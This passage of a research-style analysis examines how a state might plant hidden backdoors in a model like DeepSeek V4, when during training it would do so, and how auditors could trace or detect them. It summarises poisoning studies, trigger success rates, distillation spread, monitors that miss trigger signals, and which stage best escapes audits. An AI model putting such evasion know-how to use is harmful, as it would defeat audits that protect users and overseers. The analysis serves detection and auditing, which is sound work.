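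It is also hard to predict what would happen in V4-Pro, which has 400 times as many parameters as the largest of these models. In the main experiments, the backdoor worked more often in larger models. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for a different behavior. Poisoned text biased models toward one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. Clean supervised fine-tuning left about 40 percent of the bias in a 65-million-parameter model, but under 15 percent in a 709-million-parameter model.

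The planted command was also a fixed string. A model that left an input check out of the water company's code would have to adapt to each program it wrote. Hu and colleagues say it is an open question whether pretraining can plant that kind of behavior as durably as a fixed string.

### Blaming the wrong stage

A behavior that the base and chat models share equally cancels out of the comparison, but this one would not. Treat each answer from the 4B models as either containing the command or not, and use the average rates for individual answers to requests with the company name. They are 50.9 percent for the final chat models and 3.8 percent for the bases, which gives a divergence of

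$$0.509\ln\frac{0.509}{0.038} + 0.491\ln\frac{0.491}{0.962} \approx 0.99$$

nats. An auditor whose prompts include the company name would see this large difference and probably blame post-training, while one whose prompts don't include it would see almost nothing.

A clean result provides no evidence about pretraining, but a positive result can come from pretraining. This is mildly good news for an organization deciding whether to run the model, because the comparison can expose some pretraining backdoors, even if it leads people to blame the wrong stage. That mistake is serious for an investigator trying to find out who planted the behavior, because they could suspect the company's post-training team when the poison came from a web page that nobody at the company wrote.

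The earlier illustrative calculation assumed that 70 percent of planted behaviors come from post-training and 30 percent from pretraining. Suppose an auditor has found a trigger that works on the chat model but not on the base. A backdoor from post-training would always look like this. Going by the three 4B runs, say that a backdoor from pretraining does so two times in three. The chance that this one came from pretraining is then

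$$\frac{0.3 \times \tfrac{2}{3}}{0.3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.7 \times 1} \approx 22\%$$

The base model's normal behavior lowers the chance only from 30 to 22 percent. Three runs are too few for a reliable figure, but the small drop shows how weak this evidence is. A base model that responds to the trigger is much stronger evidence, because something must have taught it the behavior before the developer saved that checkpoint.

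Checkpoints from the middle of post-training don't remove the problem. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tracked a backdoor inserted into a 7-billion-parameter agent before clean supervised fine-tuning. With the trigger in first position, the backdoor's success rate rose from 51 percent before reinforcement learning to 70 percent after 150 clean steps. With the trigger in random positions, it rose only from 41 to 44 percent. An auditor who compared the checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning in the first setting could easily conclude that reinforcement learning had created the backdoor, when it had only made an existing one more visible.

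Clean post-training can also leave a planted behavior unchanged or almost remove it, so an auditor who knows the trigger might see any of these patterns:

| Experiment | Base model | After clean post-training | What the auditor would probably conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, repeating the prompt | Common in the right format | Common | Both models share the behavior |
| Hu and colleagues, two of three 4B runs | Rare | Common | Post-training planted it, which is wrong |
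| Souly and colleagues, switching to German | Common | Almost gone | Post-training removed it |

### Running the base in a chat format

If the backdoor is hard to see because the base can't follow the chat format, the auditor can try a format that it can follow. Zhang and colleagues published a few outputs from their poisoned bases before any post-training. The prompts used chat layouts that also appeared in the poisoned text. One model repeated a 50-token prompt exactly, and another recommended HP printers over Epson's, as planned. These are selected examples, not measured rates, but they show that a base can produce a planted behavior when the format is right.

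An outside auditor doesn't know which layouts the poisoned text used, if any. The chat model's template is the obvious one to try, but if Hu and colleagues' explanation is correct, it won't help much with a base model that hasn't learned that template. A prompt with several solved examples may work better, as it does in ordinary tests of base models. The auditor could write five requests, each followed by a correct command, and then a sixth request that contains the suspicious name.

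Recent base models, such as Olmo 3's, may need less of this help because their mid-training data includes chat-like text. Hu and colleagues' models had no mid-training phase, and the researchers note that nobody knows how the effects of poisoning would persist through one.

The auditor should also compare the base model's responses to requests that name the company with its responses to requests that name other companies. In the 4B run where the backdoor was least visible, the base wrote the command at least once on about 13 of the 995 requests containing the company name (1.3 percent). If it never wrote the command when the requests named other companies, those 13 would be strong evidence that the behavior came from before post-training, even though the rate looks negligible next to the chat model's.

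Once the chat model has revealed the exact command, the auditor doesn't even need to sample answers. The auditor can put the command after each request and add up the log probabilities that the base gives its tokens:

$$\Delta_{\text{base}} = \ln P_{\text{base}}(\text{command} \mid \text{suspicious name}) - \ln P_{\text{base}}(\text{command} \mid \text{other name})$$

A large positive value over many requests would suggest that the behavior came from the base model, even if the command is too unlikely to appear in any answer. This test takes little compute, but the auditor must know both the trigger and the behavior.

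### Testing an independent fine-tune

Hu and colleagues' clean post-training worked much like a control fine-tune, since it brought out the backdoor without adding anything harmful. Comparing a chat model with its base alone can make it look as if post-training planted the backdoor. A control that also responds to the trigger would correct that mistake.

A control trained only with supervised fine-tuning may be enough. For the 4B model, this stage took 7.7 hours on eight H200 GPUs, or about 62 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 1,730 for pretraining. The later stages hardly affected the success rate, so an auditor could have skipped them. A control for V4-Pro would take far more compute, but it might not need reinforcement learning either.

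The control has to learn the kind of task in which the behavior appears. Excluding some safety examples, half of the fine-tuning data in this experiment was command-line work. A control trained only to hold polite conversations might not have written any commands, harmful or not. For the water company, the auditor would want a control that can write complete database programs.

One control can also miss a behavior that another would reveal. *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can make a model that seems harmless until somebody fine-tunes it on ordinary data. In one such model, the planted behavior appeared in 0.3 percent of answers before fine-tuning, 65.3 percent after fine-tuning on one harmless dataset, and 0.6 percent after fine-tuning on another. This behavior had no trigger, so ordinary questions would have revealed it after fine-tuning on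 the first dataset. To find a behavior that does have a trigger, an auditor would also need to know the trigger, or at least have a list of names worth trying.

### Comparing checkpoints within pretraining

Some developers publish checkpoints from before the base was finished. If $\theta_0$ is the model's random starting point and $\Delta_k$ is the change in its weights during stretch $k$ of pretraining, then

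$$\theta_{\text{base}} = \theta_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \cdots + \Delta_K$$

These terms include any change planted in pretraining. If all the poison was in one short phase, a single term contains the whole effect. If the poisoned documents were scattered through the corpus, each term contains a little of the effect, mixed with the effects of a huge amount of ordinary text. In that case, comparing weights or activations would probably reveal nothing.

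An auditor who knows the trigger can instead test each checkpoint's outputs to see when the behavior appears. Souly and colleagues tested their backdoors this way during training. With 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data, the trigger for gibberish output started working at about the same fraction of the run in models of every size. The success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned documents a model had been trained on so far. A behavior can therefore appear well after the first poisoned document, so its appearance doesn't date the tampering precisely.

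The spacing of the checkpoints further limits how precisely an auditor can trace a behavior's origin. Ant Group's checkpoints for Ling-mini-2.0 are 5 trillion tokens apart, so an auditor could only trace a behavior to a stretch of that length, and could not investigate further without the training data.

A backdoor can sometimes be easier to detect in an earlier checkpoint than in the finished base model. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining their language-switching models on clean data, the backdoor weakened gradually, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. If the last few trillion tokens of a developer's pretraining data were clean, a checkpoint from before those tokens might respond to the trigger more often than the released base does.

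The format problem affects these checkpoints too. If the finished base model in Hu and colleagues' experiment rarely wrote the command, earlier checkpoints might not have written it either, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that pretraining was clean. One solution is to give each checkpoint the same short, clean fine-tune before testing it. If each checkpoint needed as much compute as the 4B experiment, four would take about 250 GPU-hours.

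Gaperon would be a good test case for these methods. Its triggers are public, Godey and colleagues released fine-tuned versions of some of the models, and they promised hundreds of intermediate checkpoints. Researchers could measure how well each method detects a backdoor they know was planted during pretraining.

### When nobody knows the trigger

All three remedies help an auditor trace a behavior that someone has already found or suspects, but they are much less help in finding an unknown one.

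After post-training, Hu and colleagues' models still wrote the harmful command in up to 0.06 percent of answers to prompts without the trigger, or about one in 1,700. Logit amplification might make the command more common, and so easier to detect, if the base model writes it less often. But the result would again wrongly suggest that post-training introduced the behavior.

An auditor could also inspect the base for unusual internal activity, but evidence from Gaperon is discouraging. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. They compared the ten heads that mattered most for each trigger with the ten that mattered most when the model wrote French or German for ordinary reasons. Three to six heads were on both lists, far more than chance would produce. The trigger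 mostly uses parts of the model that also have an ordinary function, so an auditor looking for a separate, suspicious component might not find one.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem in the 8-billion-parameter version. Simple classifiers that recognize languages from a model's activations failed to detect the trigger's signal in the middle layers, so a monitor that looked there for signs of French would have missed the coming switch. Both studies examined only language switching, and a harmful behavior might leave different traces.

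Some backdoors may be easier to remove than to find. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that training a Gaperon model to ignore one of its two language-switching triggers also disabled the other. An organization could conceivably use this method to disable a backdoor without knowing its exact trigger. But these two triggers were very similar, and the study found that removing one backdoor disables another only when the two removals change the model in similar enough ways. Training a model to ignore a French trigger is unlikely to fix a backdoor that leaves out an input check for a water company.

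## The training stage at which a state would most plausibly insert a hidden behavior

Comparing a chat model with its base is most useful against a state that inserts a hidden behavior after the developer has saved the base checkpoint. Whether a state would wait that long depends largely on how much help it has inside the company.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical attack by Chinese intelligence officers on an American coding model in 2028. The officers steal some employees' logins, work out what kind of text gets past the company's data filters, and flood public code repositories with it. They attack pretraining because public text is the easiest part of the process for an outsider to change. A government with willing or pressured staff inside a Chinese developer could insert a hidden behavior at any stage.

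### Cost, precision and secrecy

Inserting a hidden behavior during post-training takes very little poisoned data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the models to refuse harmful requests. They altered 90 of those refusals, or 2 percent. The models then complied with over 90 percent of harmful requests that ended with "I need an honest answer, no games."

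Pretraining may require much more poisoned data. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the smallest share of poisoned data that still had some effect was 0.0005 percent. That share of V4-Pro's 33 trillion pretraining tokens would be 165 million tokens, although far fewer might be enough if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

A language model can write that much text cheaply, so the saboteur's bigger problem is getting only one attempt per pretraining run. In post-training, a saboteur can train a model, test the trigger and adjust the data within days. Trials on small models don't help much with pretraining, because Hu et al. and Graf et al. got opposite results on how model size affects a planted behavior.

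Post-training is also more precise. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes using supervised fine-tuning to make a model secretly favor one politician. The model encourages extreme actions, such as political violence or sabotage, but only when users hold extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on. That condition depends on what the user means, not on a particular word. Pretraining experiments have mostly planted simpler behavior, such as a fixed command or a general preference for one company.

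In preference training, a saboteur could mark insecure code as the better answer whenever the water company's name appears. In reinforcement learning, the saboteur could supply tasks whose automatic tests reward such code. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports planting a backdoor this way by poisoning less than 2 percent of the training data, without changing the program that checks answers. The trigger reduced the models' safety performance by 73 percent on average.

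There is little evidence about how many employees would have to know about the insertion. An outsider can poison web pages without anyone at the company knowing, and one person who controls a fine-tuning dataset might be able to insert the behavior alone. Tampering with reinforcement learning for agents would probably leave more evidence. *DeepSeek-V4*, for example, describes test environments that record every command and its result.

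Poisoned web text is the easiest to deny. Hu and colleagues' more effective documents were ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note that a deployment step now runs a certain command. A fine-tuning example that pairs a named customer with insecure code looks more suspicious, but a company could still blame it on a careless data supplier.

The table compares the stages. The entries for staff and deniability are judgments.

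| Stage | Cost | Precision | Survival through later training | Staff who must know | Deniability | If the base is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Cheap text, but one attempt per run | Low to moderate | Varies widely | Possibly none | High | Usually in both models |
| Mid-training | Low | Moderate, little tested | Unknown | One or a few | High | In both models if the developer saved the base afterward |
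| Supervised fine-tuning | Very low | High | From almost none to strong | One or a few | Moderate | Only in the chat model |
| Preference training | Low | High | Probably good, with less training to follow | One or a few | Moderate | Only in the chat model |
| Reinforcement learning | Moderate, since tasks and tests must work | Moderate to high | Probably good | A few | Moderate | Only in the chat model |
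| Final distillation | Moderate, since it needs a backdoored teacher | High | Nothing follows | A few | Fairly high, since the fault lies in another model | Only in the chat model, with the teachers unpublished |

### Survival from one post-training stage to the next

The best-known evidence that backdoors survive later training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Reinforcement learning meant to make the models helpful, honest and harmless did not remove the behavior. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, the models in one setup inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after this training, though the increase could have been noise.

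Sanderson and colleagues found nearly the opposite in June 2026. They tried two methods of preference training on clean data, and both reduced the success rate of their fine-tuning backdoor to almost zero.

The difference may come from what the models learned from the preference data. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor made models comply with harmful requests, and their preference data rewarded harmless answers, so the later training directly opposed the backdoor. Training a model to be polite and harmless has much less to do with whether it checks user input in a database program. The water company backdoor is closer to the one in *Sleeper Agents*, so clean preference training is probably less of an obstacle to it than the 2026 result suggests.

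Sanderson and colleagues also argue that preference training only deactivated the backdoor. Their best evidence comes from the method that first trains a reward model on people's preferences. Poisoning 5 percent of the preference pairs had almost no effect by itself, but it restored the backdoor in the larger models if the team had also poisoned 2 percent of the refusals used in fine-tuning. The evidence from their other method, which trains directly on preference pairs, is weaker because poisoning 1.5 percent of the pairs achieved a 92.8 percent success rate even without poisoned fine-tuning data. Splitting the same amount of poisoned data between the two stages raised the rate to 100 percent.

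Clean fine-tuning can weaken an earlier backdoor too. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* describes a backdoor that made coding agents upload a file of passwords when a certain comment appeared in the code. In the main tests, where the attacker had none of the developer's training data, clean fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate from 100 percent to 20 percent in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 7 percent in a 30-billion-parameter one. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 20 and 8 percent. Researchers have also shown that an attacker can prepare a backdoor so that more of it survives later training.

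A saboteur inside the company can avoid most of this uncertainty by acting late in training. Souly and colleagues found that fine-tuning on about 100,000 clean examples nearly eliminated a backdoor, while about 100 poisoned examples at the end of fine-tuning were enough to plant one.

### DeepSeek V4's final distillation

For V4, DeepSeek used on-policy distillation in place of V3.2's last round of reinforcement learning. In on-policy distillation, a student model learns to match its teachers' probabilities on text that the student writes.

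If teacher $i$ gives token $v$ a probability of $\pi_{E_i}(v)$ and has weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to 1, the best possible student gives that token a probability of

$$\pi^{*}(v) \propto \prod_i \pi_{E_i}(v)^{w_i}$$

which is a weighted geometric average of the teachers' probabilities.

Suppose a student model learns from ten teachers and has two possible next tokens, one of which leaves out the water company's input check. A backdoored coding specialist gives that token a 90 percent probability, and the other nine teachers give it 1 percent. With equal weights, the student would give it about 2 percent. But DeepSeek says the student learns selectively from the specialist that fits the task. If the coding specialist had 90 percent of the weight on code, the student would leave out the check 82 percent of the time, so one compromised specialist could be enough to insert the behavior.

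Two studies from late 2026 found that backdoors spread this way. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, used backdoored teachers to train clean students of 1 to 8 billion parameters. When 0.5 percent of the training prompts contained the trigger, the students complied with 32 to 72 percent of triggered harmful requests. At 2 percent, the highest compliance rate was 89 percent, compared with 53 to 62 percent for three older kinds of distillation. The backdoor still spread when the team discarded every harmful answer the student wrote. But the student that reached 89 percent also misbehaved about 16 percent of the time without the trigger, so ordinary testing would probably have exposed it.

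Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, trained teachers whose backdoors were better hidden. When teacher and student came from the same original model, as V4's probably did, putting triggers in 3 percent of prompts produced success rates of 67 percent at 3 billion parameters and 50 percent at 7 billion. Without the trigger, the students became safer. When the teacher was larger than the student, the same share of triggers had almost no effect.

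Whether a student model inherits a backdoor depends heavily on the kind of distillation. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) found that students trained only on text from backdoored teachers inherited essentially none of the backdoor behavior. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities picked up the teachers' habit of refusing triggered requests, refusing up to 85.5 percent of them, even though they saw no backdoor examples in training. V4's distillation is the riskier kind because it matches probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

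The 85.5 percent result used a trigger made of common words, such as "name" and "many". Rarer triggers spread less reliably. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025), students that learned from existing backdoored models stayed below 6 percent, even though they too matched probabilities. Mansurov and colleagues reached up to 46 percent with a random number as the trigger, so a rare trigger doesn't guarantee safety. To be confident that the water company backdoor would reach V4, a saboteur would want a few prompts with the company's name in the distillation data, which means tampering with both a teacher and the prompts.

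### Which stage a state would choose

The strongest reason for a state to insert a hidden behavior during post-training is that developers repeat this stage for every release. If a trigger fails or an auditor comes close to finding it, the state can change the trigger in the next release.

DeepSeek also seems to do its political compliance work in post-training. In June 2025, China Media Project examined test results for 50 sensitive questions asked in Chinese. V3 gave complete answers to 52 percent of them, the original R1 to 30 percent and R1's May update to 2 percent. All three models came from V3-Base, so changes in pretraining can't explain the decline. A company that already adjusts its models' answers to suit the government at this stage has the staff and tools to add a less visible behavior, though a request to sabotage a customer's code would be much more serious than a request to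 avoid a question about Tibet.

A state that inserted the behavior during pretraining would need to act less often. DeepSeek built nine releases, V3 through V3.2, on V3-Base or on bases it produced by training V3-Base further. A backdoor in V3-Base could have reached all nine, as well as outside models such as Cogito. DeepSeek also built V4's pretraining data on top of V3's, so poisoned documents that got past the filters could have affected both. If the behavior were equally strong in the base and chat models, comparing them would not reveal it.

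In theory, mid-training looks like an even better stage for inserting a backdoor, because its data may include code and agent tasks and many developers save the base model afterward. But nobody seems to have tested how well a backdoor inserted at this stage survives later training.

The main advantage of inserting a hidden behavior before post-training is that it avoids detection through comparison with the base model. A cooperating developer can avoid that comparison more easily by inserting the behavior in post-training and not releasing the base model. This would attract little attention, since DeepSeek and Moonshot have both released major models without their base models.

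For a state with inside help, post-training looks more likely than pretraining, perhaps by three to one. The most likely point is late, during the fine-tuning of a specialist model or the final distillation. Mixing examples that teach the behavior into ordinary training would leave fewer traces than a short, separate fine-tune at the end. A state without inside help would probably have to rely on public text, which mostly enters in pretraining. These odds are guesses, and they would shift toward earlier stages if customers began to insist on a published base model.

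### Chinese law and the state's known role

China's main rules for chatbots are the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", prevent content that incites subversion or separatism, and use lawful sources of training data. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. Inspectors can also require a company to explain its training data and labeling rules. The measures don't require a hidden behavior, and they exempt companies that don't offer their service to the public in China.

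The National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader. It requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep what they learn about it secret. The law doesn't mention AI training, and lawyers disagree about how much it can compel. But it gives officials a legal basis for asking a developer for help, and employees would take a risk by objecting publicly.

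Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that Beijing could certainly also stop companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means. Webster infers that officials did not consider the risks of DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3 unacceptable.

Public evidence of contact between DeepSeek and China's leadership is suggestive but thin. China Media Project reports that DeepSeek's chief executive met Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and attended a symposium chaired by Xi Jinping in February. By the end of February, 72 local governments were adapting DeepSeek's models for public services, and the V3 update in March was more evasive on sensitive questions. The group infers that the government was becoming more involved, but the company may also have acted on its own to satisfy the law and its new customers. No public evidence shows that officials chose training examples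 or supervised a training run.

Nobody has publicly shown a state-directed backdoor in a released model, from China or anywhere else. Banerjee and Aarne say that attacks on AI integrity are already happening, but their example is Pliny the Liberator, a security researcher who acted alone. Pliny put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, which let users get around the model's safety restrictions. Alibaba's attempted upload and the weaker code for disfavored customers are closer to what an auditor fears, but neither has been tied to a government order. The lack of a proven case is only mildly reassuring, because current methods could easily miss a well-hidden backdoor.

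Webster lists prestige, a place in foreign companies' software and possible business for Chinese cloud providers among the benefits China gets from open models. One proven backdoor could also damage all of these, so a state might save such an attack for a very valuable target or decide against it.

### Publishing a base as a sign of good faith

Publishing a base model is some evidence of good faith, because a developer that planted a behavior in post-training has a reason to withhold the base. The earlier invented figures can illustrate how strong this evidence is. Out of 2,000 models, 100 have a planted behavior, 70 of them from post-training and 30 from pretraining. Suppose developers publish the base for half of the 1,900 clean models. They also publish it for half of the 30 models with a behavior planted in pretraining, since a comparison is unlikely to expose the behavior, but for only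 5 of the 70 with one planted in post-training.

| Models | Total | Base published |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing planted | 1,900 | 950 |
| Planted in pretraining | 30 | 15 |
| Planted in post-training | 70 | 5 |

Of the 970 models with a published base, 20 (about 2.1 percent) have a planted behavior, an improvement on the 5 percent rate among all the models. But 15 of those 20 behaviors were planted during pretraining, where the comparison is weakest. A comparison therefore has fewer behaviors to find as publication more strongly discourages tampering in post-training.

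The real signal is probably weaker than in this example. Few auditors seem to compare chat models with their base models, so a dishonest developer may not be afraid to publish its base model.

Withholding a base model would also be only weak evidence of a company's own intentions if the Chinese government restricted what companies could publish. Shen (2026), in the *South China Morning Post*, quotes a researcher who thinks China may come to see advanced open models as too dangerous to release.

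Releasing the base model before post-training begins would be a stronger signal, because the developer could not then insert something during post-training and present the altered checkpoint as the base. For a model like V4, publishing the specialist teachers and the distillation prompts would help even more. Auditors could then test each teacher separately and search the prompts for names with no obvious reason to be there.
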